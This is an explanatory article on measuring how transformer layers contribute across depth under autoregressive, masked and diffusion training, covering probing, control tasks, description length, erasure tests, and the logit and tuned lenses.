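# Measuring How Transformers Use Their Depth under Autoregressive, Masked and Diffusion Training

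## What does it mean for a transformer to use its depth?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence, usually of text, into predictions by passing it through a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own learned weights. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and the larger ones tend to be deeper. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes models with 12 and 24 layers, while OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Every layer uses memory and computing time whether or not it contributes much, so researchers measure each layer's contribution and plot the results from input to output as a *depth profile*. The profile's shape might depend on how the layers connect or on the model's training task.

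### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a transformer processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into *tokens*, which Xiao and Zhu (2026) treat as the basic units of text in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. A token can be a word or a piece of one. For simplicity, we will treat each of the seven words in the sentence *The ferry to Dover leaves at noon* as one token.

The model looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) that usually encodes both the word and its position. This vector starts the token's *residual stream*, a running vector to which every layer adds an update. A layer makes its update in two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens. For example, it might carry the fact that the subject is singular from *ferry* to *leaves*. The feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position.

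Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the computation inside layer $\ell$ as follows, with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream that enters the layer:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad \hat h_\ell = h_\ell + a_\ell$$

$$m_\ell = \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = \hat h_\ell + m_\ell$$

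Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The standard version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The layer's whole update is $a_\ell + m_\ell$, which equals $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$. Adding up the updates of all $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model normalises $h_L$ once more, computes one score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

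*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers "read" from it and "write" to it through linear projections. Because each layer's output is added to the stream, it stays there until another layer cancels it. Layer 20 can therefore use something that layer 3 wrote, even if the sixteen layers in between don't use it.

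This is also why a researcher can remove a layer without breaking the stack. Skipping layer $\ell$ means setting $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell$. The next layer still receives a vector of the right width that contains everything the earlier layers added and lacks only layer $\ell$'s term. In a network without the additive path, each layer's output replaces its input, so the next layer would receive a kind of vector it never received in training.

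The idea comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from two kinds of trained image classifier. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no additive path, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 removable modules, most single deletions made no noticeable difference. They attribute this to the $2^n$ routes from input to output in a residual network with $n$ modules, since the signal can pass through each module or around it. Deleting one module removes half of these routes and leaves the rest intact.

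The same algebra holds for a transformer, but skipping a layer may still do harm, because every layer above the skipped one receives an altered input and may compute something different. How much harm this does, if any, has to be measured.

The equations above describe a *pre-norm* transformer, which normalises the stream before each sublayer. A *post-norm* transformer normalises after adding the sublayer's output. For a sublayer $f$ with input $x$, the two rules are:

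$$\text{pre-norm: } x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{post-norm: } \mathrm{Norm}(x + f(x))$$

The original transformer and BERT are post-norm, a design that produces large gradients near the output at the start of training and makes training unstable unless the learning rate begins very low (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*). Pre-norm is now the standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). In a post-norm model, the residual stream is no longer a simple sum of the layers' contributions, because each normalisation rescales everything that earlier layers added. The difference $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$ then mixes the layer's own contribution with the rescaling, so differences between BERT and a recent pre-norm model may come from the type of residual stream as well as the training task.

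### Causal and two-way attention

At each position, the attention step computes a weighted average of information from other positions. Under *causal* attention, every position to the right gets a weight of zero, so the state at *Dover* can depend only on *The ferry to Dover*. It is the same whether the sentence continues with *leaves at noon* or *sank in 1953*. Under *two-way* attention, any position in the sequence can get a nonzero weight, so the state at *Dover* can also depend on *leaves at noon*.

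Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model, and describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from this restriction. The choice of attention is tied to the choice of training task. If a model with two-way attention had to predict the next token at every position, attention could copy the answer from the input, moving *leaves* to the position that has to predict it. Developers who want two-way attention therefore have to hide the tokens the model must predict.

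### Three training objectives

The *autoregressive objective* is to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a sequence of $N$ tokens $x^1, \dots, x^N$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AR}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. The ferry sentence gives seven terms. If the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to *leaves* after *The ferry to Dover*, that term is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$; a probability of 1 would make it zero. Thanks to causal attention, a single pass yields all seven terms at once.

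The *masked objective* is to recover a fixed share of hidden tokens from the context on both sides. Write $M$ for the set of chosen positions and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid \tilde{x})$$

BERT's training procedure chooses 15% of token positions at random, and the model predicts the original tokens at all of them in one pass. For example, it might receive *The ferry to Dover ___ at noon* and have to recover *leaves*. The other six tokens are only context and don't contribute to the loss. The blank is a special mask token that never appears when people later apply the model to ordinary text. To reduce this mismatch, Devlin and colleagues used the mask token for only 80% of the chosen positions, put a random token in another 10%, and left the last 10% unchanged.

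The *masked diffusion objective* also hides tokens and also uses two-way attention, but the share of hidden tokens varies from one training example to the next. The best-known large model of this kind is LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training sequence they draw a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, mask each token independently with probability $t$ to obtain $x_t$, and compute

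$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{diffusion}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{mask}] \, \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so only masked tokens count. At $t = 0.15$, about one word of the ferry sentence is masked, and its term has a weight of 6.7. At $t = 0.9$, about six words are masked, each with a weight of 1.1. On average, $tN$ tokens are masked and each has weight $1/t$, so the total weight averages $N$ at any masking rate, though each masked token counts for more when the rate is low.

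With this weighting, learning to fill in masked tokens also trains a model of whole texts. Nie and colleagues note that the loss is an upper bound on the model's average negative log-likelihood, which autoregressive training minimises directly. An equivalent form, which they use for evaluation, draws a whole number $k$ between 1 and $N$, masks exactly $k$ of the $N$ tokens, and weights their loss by $N/k$. Its average over $k$ is the total negative log-likelihood the model would accumulate, on average, if it predicted the sentence one token at a time in random order. A masked diffusion model therefore learns an average over every order (5,040 of them for seven tokens), while an autoregressive model learns only the left-to-right order.

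The weight $1/t$ can be changed. The adaptation experiments in *dQwen3.5* (2026) give every masked token equal weight, which puts more emphasis on heavily masked sequences. The ferry sentence then counts six times as much at $t = 0.9$ as at $t = 0.15$.

Masked and masked diffusion training are closely related. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* that the diffusion loss is a weighted average of ordinary masked-language-modelling losses, one for each masking rate. The network also does not need $t$ as an input, because the number of blanks roughly indicates it. *Trion-1* (2026), a model of language and proteins, uses the same $1/t$ loss without requiring an explicit time signal. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) tests whether existing masked models can be reused as text generators. If the two kinds of model use their layers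 differently, the cause must be either something fairly narrow, such as the range of masking rates, or a difference unrelated to the loss.

They differ more in how people use them. To write a seven-token reply, LLaDA starts from seven blanks. Suppose it takes four *denoising steps*, each a full pass through the stack. In the first step it predicts all seven tokens, keeps the two predictions with the highest confidence, perhaps *The* and *to*, and masks the other five again. The second step uses those two words as context, and the process repeats until no blanks remain. An autoregressive model would need seven passes, each adding one token to the end. A 32-layer diffusion model that takes four steps applies 128 layers in total, but its depth profile describes the 32 layers of a single pass. That profile could well change between the first step, when nearly everything is blank, and the last.

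### Four meanings of "using depth"

"The model uses this layer" can mean at least four things, and researchers measure them in different ways.

In the weakest sense, a transformer uses a layer if researchers can decode a property of the input, such as whether the subject is singular, from the layer's internal state. They usually do this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on those states. In a second sense, it uses a layer if the layer changes the state, either because its update is large relative to the residual stream it enters or because the update points in a new direction.

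A third meaning is that later computation depends on the layer. Researchers measure this by skipping the layer and recording how much the updates of the layers above it change. This change is the layer's *propagated effect*. *DepthBench* (2026), for example, gives each pair of layers a score that increases with how much removing the first layer changes the second layer's update. In causal models, researchers can also restrict this measurement to later tokens. Two-way models have no equivalent direction, so *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) skips a layer at some positions and records the effect at masked positions where the layer still runs.

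The last meaning is that task performance depends on the layer, so that the model gives worse answers without it.

An invented model shows how far these can come apart. It has four layers, and its only job is to choose between *leaves* and *leave* after *The ferry to Dover* or *The ferries to Dover*. At the position of *Dover*, its residual stream holds three numbers, all zero at the start. (Normalisation plays no part here.)

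- Layer 1 finds the subject by attention and writes +1 in the first slot for a singular subject or −1 for a plural one.
- Layer 2 reads the first slot and adds ten times its value to the second.
- Layer 3 copies the first slot into the third.
- Layer 4 reads the first slot and subtracts ten times its value from the second.

The output depends only on the third slot. A positive number gives *leaves*, a negative number gives *leave*, and zero gives a coin toss.

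| Layer | Probe accuracy after the layer | Size of update | Later updates if skipped | Task accuracy if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | all vanish | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 10 | unchanged | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 1 | unchanged | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 10 | no later layers | 100% |

The probe does not distinguish between the layers, because the first slot keeps its value through all of them. Layer 2 makes an update ten times the size of layer 1's, but the model answers just as well without it. Layer 3 changes the stream by only about a tenth of the stream's length and has no effect on layer 4, yet skipping it reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Layer 2 is therefore redundant by task accuracy and propagated effect, even though its update is one of the two largest in the model. Whether a layer is redundant depends on the measure. *Effective depth*, the layer at which a chosen measure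 crosses a chosen threshold, likewise depends on both choices.

Trained models show similar gaps. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that a linear probe could tell from BERT's final states whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they erased that information by repeatedly removing the directions in the state that a linear classifier could use, BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information, which a probe could recover about as well, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%.

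The erasure behind that second figure removed 585 of the 768 directions in the state. Removing 585 random directions already lowered accuracy to 56.5%, so a good part of the damage came from removing so many directions, whatever they encoded. For the phrase-boundary result, Elazar and colleagues intervened at the top of the stack, and BERT may have used the boundaries in lower layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws on this line of work, including the later requirement that an erasure remove all of the target property and little else.

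A layer can also affect the output when a probe finds little in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in simple synthetic images. The researchers copied internal states from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed to match. In the middle layers, copying the state of a single object's patch could change the count, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their states had no effect. The mismatch can therefore occur in both directions within one model, though a single small model fine-tuned on images of black rectangles can't show how common it is.

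The third and fourth meanings can also differ in language models. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B, an autoregressive model from Meta, on a small sample of school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little influence on the layers above it, but changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. A change in output probabilities is not strictly a change in task performance, because the top answer can stay the same.

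### Does the objective decide which layers do the useful work?

The training objective may affect how a transformer uses its depth. In an autoregressive model, the stream at *Dover* starts as a representation of *Dover* and must become a prediction of *leaves*. In a masked model, the stream at a blank starts with no word, and all information about the missing word must arrive from other positions through attention. Under heavy diffusion masking, most of those positions are blank too, so the first layers have very little to combine. But all three kinds of model are stacks of the same residual layers, and the profile might come mostly from that shared design. Siji and colleagues examined 26 protein models trained with autoregressive, masked and diffusion objectives, and under all three they found late layers whose removal had little effect on later computation. In every model family that was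 not autoregressive, they also found a second region of weak effects among the early layers.

Comparing published models cannot easily settle this. LLaDA 8B and Meta's LLaMA3 8B score almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (65.9 and 65.4), but LLaMA3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion, and the two models differ in attention details and feed-forward width. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) identifies separating the effect of the objective from the effects of architecture and initial weights as a central difficulty. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a tighter comparison between two 160-million-parameter models trained identically except for the objective. Even in a matched pair like that, changing the objective would normally also mean changing from causal to two-way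 attention.

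## What can a trained probe show about a layer?

If a probe can predict a property of text outside its training set, the layer's state contains information about that property in a form that this kind of classifier can extract. Probing does not change the model, and repeating it at every layer shows how well the property can be predicted at each depth.

### From saved states to a profile

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They run labelled sentences through the frozen model and save the residual stream after each layer. They then choose which token positions to use. In *The ferry to Dover leaves at noon*, they might take the state at *Dover*, just before the verb. For a property of a whole text, such as sentiment, they can average the states of all its tokens.

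They then train a separate probe for each layer. A linear probe computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the saved state and training sets the matrix $A$ and the offset $b$. The softmax turns one score per label into probabilities. Finally, the researcher measures accuracy on held-out texts and plots it from the first layer to the last.

Small mistakes in this routine can distort the profile. Tokens from one sentence share a context, so a random split of tokens lets the probe train on near-copies of its test items. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) avoids this by dividing whole sequences into training and test sets. Jiang also notes that the standard software for Pythia, a family of autoregressive transformers, applies the final normalisation to the last state it returns but not to the others. This difference alone may cause a jump at the end of a profile.

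### Hidden words and masking rates

In a masked or diffusion model, some positions hold a word and others a blank. If *leaves* is visible, its own vector gives the probe some evidence of a verb before any layer has run. The probe doesn't have that evidence if the word is hidden. The profile from a probe trained on both kinds of position therefore depends partly on the proportion of each.

Elazar and colleagues probed BERT's final states for detailed part-of-speech tags and got 89.5% accuracy for visible words but 78.3% for masked ones. For whether a word begins a phrase, accuracy was almost equal (85.1% and 85.5%), presumably because phrase boundaries depend more on the neighbouring words. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy separately for visible and masked positions at each layer. Accuracy rises with depth at both and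 stays higher at visible positions, but only the rise at masked positions shows that late layers recover missing content.

The masking rate matters for a similar reason. When only *leaves* is masked, *ferry* shows that the verb should be singular. At a rate of 0.9, *ferry* is probably masked too. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes probes of LLaDA's masked positions at rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the states were easier to decode at low rates. Researchers who compare layers or models therefore have to fix the rate or, if they probe during generation, the denoising step.

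### Is it the layer or the probe?

A probe for part of speech can do well without help from any layer, because many words nearly always have the same tag. One control is to train a probe on the word vectors at layer 0, before any layer has run. Voita and Titov (2020) did this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* with ELMo, an older language model made of recurrent layers rather than transformer layers. Their probe's accuracy was 93.7% on the word vectors, 97.5% after the first layer and 97.3% after the second, so context added less than four percentage points.

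Another control is an untrained model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) passed ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on the network's output, against 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Random weights still mix each word with its neighbours, and the probe can use that mixture. On accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech from training.

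Hewitt and Liang invented *control tasks* to find out how much the probe itself was contributing. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all contexts, so *leaves* might always count as an adverb. A probe can only solve this task by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, because it was much better at memorising the random tags.

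Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe predict tags without using a representation of part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as too unlike language, because real tagging has to treat *love* as a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, while a control task rewards a pure lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in that study, although other tests there indicated the opposite. Control tasks assume, perhaps wrongly, that a model's states can't encode the random task.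 Low selectivity also doesn't prove that a property is absent. It leaves open what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

The control also has to match the shortcut the probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned random labels to positions instead of words, because the likely shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning.

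Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the states, but only the sender has the labels. The *description length* is the number of bits it takes to send the labels. In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits them in blocks. The first block holds $n_1$ labels, each with $K$ possible values, and they cost $\log_2 K$ bits apiece. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block:

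$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

Here $S$ is the number of blocks, $B_j$ is the set of examples in block $j$, and $q_j$ is the probability given by the probe after training on all earlier blocks. For example, suppose 400 positive-or-negative labels are split into blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.9 in the third, those blocks take 32 and 30 bits, for a total of 162. If the probe on another layer learns nothing from the first 100 examples but also reaches 0.9 after 200, it needs 230 bits in total. The final accuracy could be the same for both layers, but the property is harder to learn from the second.

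On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. The real tags took 96 kilobits with the first layer and 115 with the second, so description length ranks the first layer higher, the reverse of the ranking by selectivity. I don't think either ranking is a mistake, because easy access to word identity lowers a layer's selectivity but shortens the description if it helps to predict the tag.

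They also trained probes on a version of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors. Its two layers had almost the same description length for every property. In the trained model, the second layer usually had a longer description length than the first.

### Sentiment in four diffusion models

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, probed four diffusion models for whether a film review was positive or negative. LLaDA has 32 layers. Dream has 28 and was converted from the autoregressive model Qwen2.5. MDLM and SEDD are small 12-layer models with the same architecture and training text but different losses. The researchers masked a random half of each of 2,000 reviews, using three different masks per review, averaged the states over all positions, and trained a linear probe at every layer.

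The table gives accuracy in per cent at selected layers. The figures in brackets are the share of the gain from layer 0 to the peak that each layer has reached. For LLaDA at layer 14, that is $(95.5 - 86.4)/(98.1 - 86.4)$, or 78%.

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | About halfway | Peak | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.4 | 88.1 (15%) | 95.5 at layer 14 (78%) | 98.1 at layer 23 | 97.9 (98%) |
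| Dream | 88.5 | 90.7 (23%) | 97.6 at layer 13 (94%) | 98.2 at layer 17 | 98.0 (98%) |
| MDLM | 80.9 | 82.2 (34%) | 82.7 at layer 5 (47%) | 84.7 at layer 8 | 84.4 (92%) |
| SEDD | 81.5 | 77.8 (below start) | 78.6 at layer 5 (below start) | 83.2 at layer 11 | 83.2 (100%) |

LLaDA reaches 43% of its gain by layer 8 and 93% by layer 20, where accuracy is 97.3%. Dream gets there sooner, perhaps because its training started from autoregressive weights, but the two models also differ in size and training data.

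Probes could already read most of the information at layer 0. If half the reviews are positive, guessing gives 50% accuracy. LLaDA's peak accuracy is 48.1 points above that, and its layer 0 accuracy is 36.4 points above it, or 76% of the peak's gain. The equivalent figures are 80% for Dream, 89% for MDLM and 95% for SEDD. This is not surprising, since words like *superb* and *dull* reveal a lot about sentiment without any further processing. However, the model may already have done some processing by layer 0. The numbering from 0 to 31 suggests that LLaDA's "layer 0" is the output of its first layer, although Zhou and colleagues attribute the high starting accuracy to the input embeddings.

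The effective depth depends on the threshold. Among the layers in the published table, LLaDA first passes 95% accuracy at layer 14 but does not pass 90% of its gain until layer 20. The effective depth also depends on the property being probed. When Zhou and colleagues probed for the topic of news articles, LLaDA's probe accuracy peaked at layer 28 instead of 23. With 2,000 reviews, differences of a few tenths of a point between neighbouring layers mean little, so the exact peaks are less reliable than the overall shapes.

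SEDD's probe accuracy follows a different pattern, falling from 81.5% at layer 0 to between 77% and 79% at layers 1 to 5, then climbing to 83.2% at the last layer. SEDD's score entropy loss trains the model to estimate how probabilities change when one token replaces another. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this training leads the early layers to disrupt the sentiment information in the embeddings and later layers to rebuild it. The comparison with MDLM makes the loss a plausible cause, but it includes only one trained model of each kind, so the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs.

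Jiang gives a more tightly controlled example of a training target changing a profile. Jiang trained two groups of four-layer transformers on the same strings of brackets, one to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and the other to predict how many brackets were open, then probed both for the bracket type. At the third layer, probe accuracy was 96% in the first group and 54% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. In larger pretrained models, however, the difference disappeared when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy.

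### Probing across denoising steps

A diffusion model can also be probed across denoising steps. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) kept the layer fixed and followed LLaDA's final-layer states through 32 steps. The inputs were short Wikipedia passages with 40% of their tokens masked at the start. In each of three runs, Lu trained linear probes on 1,000 passages and tested them on 200 others, with each probe shared across all steps.

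Accuracy for part of speech rose from 57.9% at the first step to 60.2% at the last. For broad categories such as names, numbers and function words, it rose from 59.8% to 62.3%, and for the exact token from 13.4% to 15.5%. The broad properties were far easier to read throughout, but all three accuracies rose by only two to three points. The gain for part of speech is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was three to four points. The averages also include positions that LLaDA had already filled in, so visible tokens make up a growing share of them as generation proceeds.

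The low figure for exact tokens is due more to the probe than to LLaDA. A third of the test tokens never appeared in the probe's training data, so it could not name them. LLaDA's own output head, which uses the same final states, correctly predicted 63% of the tokens that settled early and about a third of those that settled later.

Lu also interrupted generation, hid a fifth of the filled-in tokens again, and let LLaDA continue. Final accuracy fell by about one point when Lu did this at the first step and by about 11 points around steps 15 to 18. Readability had barely changed between those steps, so a flat probe curve didn't mean that every step was equally sensitive. Part of the difference in accuracy may reflect how many tokens LLaDA had filled in by then.

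### Readable is not the same as used

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the model's states and measuring how much the model's predictions get worse. Elazar and colleagues did this to BERT with *amnesic probing*, which removes directions from the states until no linear probe can predict the property better than always guessing the most common answer. Across six linguistic properties in BERT's final states, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation (about 0.09) with the damage to word prediction, though six properties are too few to establish whether the two are related.

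Erasure can remove more than the researchers intended. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For detailed part-of-speech tags, this raised word-prediction accuracy from 12.3% to 92.7%, so the missing tags could account for most of the lost accuracy. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had probably removed other information too.

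Many studies use a quicker test and delete only the single direction that the probe found. For a direction $\hat w$ of length 1, the altered state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\hat w.$$

Jiang shows why this can fail. Suppose a state stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second, but the information remains in the state either way. When Jiang trained new probes after such deletions, they recovered essentially the original accuracy in every case checked.

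The deletion still measures how sensitive the model is to that one direction. Jiang fine-tuned two Pythia transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model, to track how deeply brackets were nested. The table shows the percentage of above-chance task accuracy that each model lost, with standard deviations over four fine-tuning runs.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Loss there | Most sensitive layer | Loss there |
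|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

In all three models, the probe detected nesting depth most accurately at a later layer than the one where deleting the probe's direction did the most harm. The difference is clearest in Mamba. In the two transformers, the harm varied so much between runs that it is uncertain exactly which layer is most sensitive. But when Pythia-160M had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the probe's accuracy and the harm from deletion both peaked at layer 11.

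Deleting one direction may understate how much a model uses the information. On that odd-or-even task, it reduced Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy by at most 3.6%. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, up to a limit of 256 out of 768, and the reduction rose to 71%, compared with 2.4% for random directions. On the bracket task, the same procedure reduced above-chance accuracy by 92%, but removing random directions reduced it by 42%, so the result is harder to interpret. Jiang ran the repeated removal only at the first layer where the property became readable, so the results don't show at which layer it would reduce accuracy most.

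Diffusion models can show a similar mismatch. Zhou and colleagues pushed MDLM's states towards positive or negative sentiment during generation. Pushing at layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points, compared with 59.8 at layers 9 to 11, although probes did best from layer 8 onwards. In SEDD, later layers were better for both probing and pushing. Pushing at layers 8 to 10 changed the share by 90.8 points, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the training loss. But a strong push can change the output even along a direction that plays little part in normal generation.

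## How can a layer's progress toward the output be read without changing the model?

To measure a layer's progress toward the output, researchers decode a token prediction from the layer's state and compare it with the model's final prediction. They also measure how far each layer moves the state. Both measurements use states saved from an ordinary pass, so neither can establish what later layers depend on. A probe may not measure progress toward the output, because it tracks a property that a researcher chose, such as sentiment, and a layer can make sentiment easier to read without bringing the model any closer to choosing a word.

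### The logit lens

The model computes its token scores, or *logits*, by multiplying the normalised final state by a matrix $W_U$. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this output step to the state at an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what this leaves out. If $u_k$ is the whole update of layer $k$, the model's actual scores are

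$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} u_k\Big)W_U.$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

On GPT-2, the decoded predictions move fairly steadily toward the final answer with depth. Other models are harder to read. On a sample passage, the logit lens produced no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

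This doesn't mean the early layers of these models have done nothing. One problem is that the later updates, which the logit lens skips, may have an average far from zero. Suppose the later layers always add a vector that lowers the score of *the*. Without that vector, the logit lens might rank *the* first everywhere, even if the state already gives *leaves* a higher score than *leave*.

Another problem is that a model can store the same information in different directions at different depths, while $W_U$ fits only the final layer. The invented four-layer model from earlier is an extreme case. Layer 1 writes the subject's number in the first slot, but the output depends only on the third, which stays empty until layer 3. The logit lens would do no better than chance after layers 1 and 2, although a probe is 100% accurate at both. In trained models, the directions change more gradually. Belrose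 and colleagues found that the covariance of Pythia 12B's states changed smoothly with depth after they removed two channels with very high variance that appear at layer 4.

They also checked whether the lens favours particular tokens. An unbiased readout would give each token the same average probability over a large body of text as the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 12B and the smallest Pythia model in the comparison, which has 160 million parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

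### The tuned lens

The *tuned lens* corrects for both problems by training a small adapter, or *translator*, for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ can stand in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can move information into the directions that the output step expects. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution $p_L$ and the lens's distribution $p_\ell$:

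$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_{v} p_L(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p_L(v)}{p_\ell(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Each translator starts as the identity, with $b_\ell = 0$, so before training the tuned lens equals the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens.

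The translators can be large. For a stream with 4,096 channels, each layer's translator needs about 16.8 million parameters. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced this number by restricting how far each $A_\ell$ can depart from the identity, and could then train 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3. In GPT-2 Small, the earliest layers remained the furthest from the final prediction even with unrestricted translators.

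The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and was much less biased. Belrose and colleagues also found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's predictions and removed them from the model's states. This tended to change the model's own output disproportionately, which is evidence that the lens uses some of the same information as the model.

Training the lens on the model's output instead of the correct next token keeps it from learning facts that the model never uses. However, the final output is not always the best prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested a tuned lens on sequences from a known random process, for which the correct next-token probabilities can be calculated. Readouts from intermediate layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's final output was. Later layers may have made the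 predictions worse, or the simple translator may have smoothed out errors in its target. A falling KL curve therefore shows only that the readouts are getting closer to the model's final output, which may be wrong.

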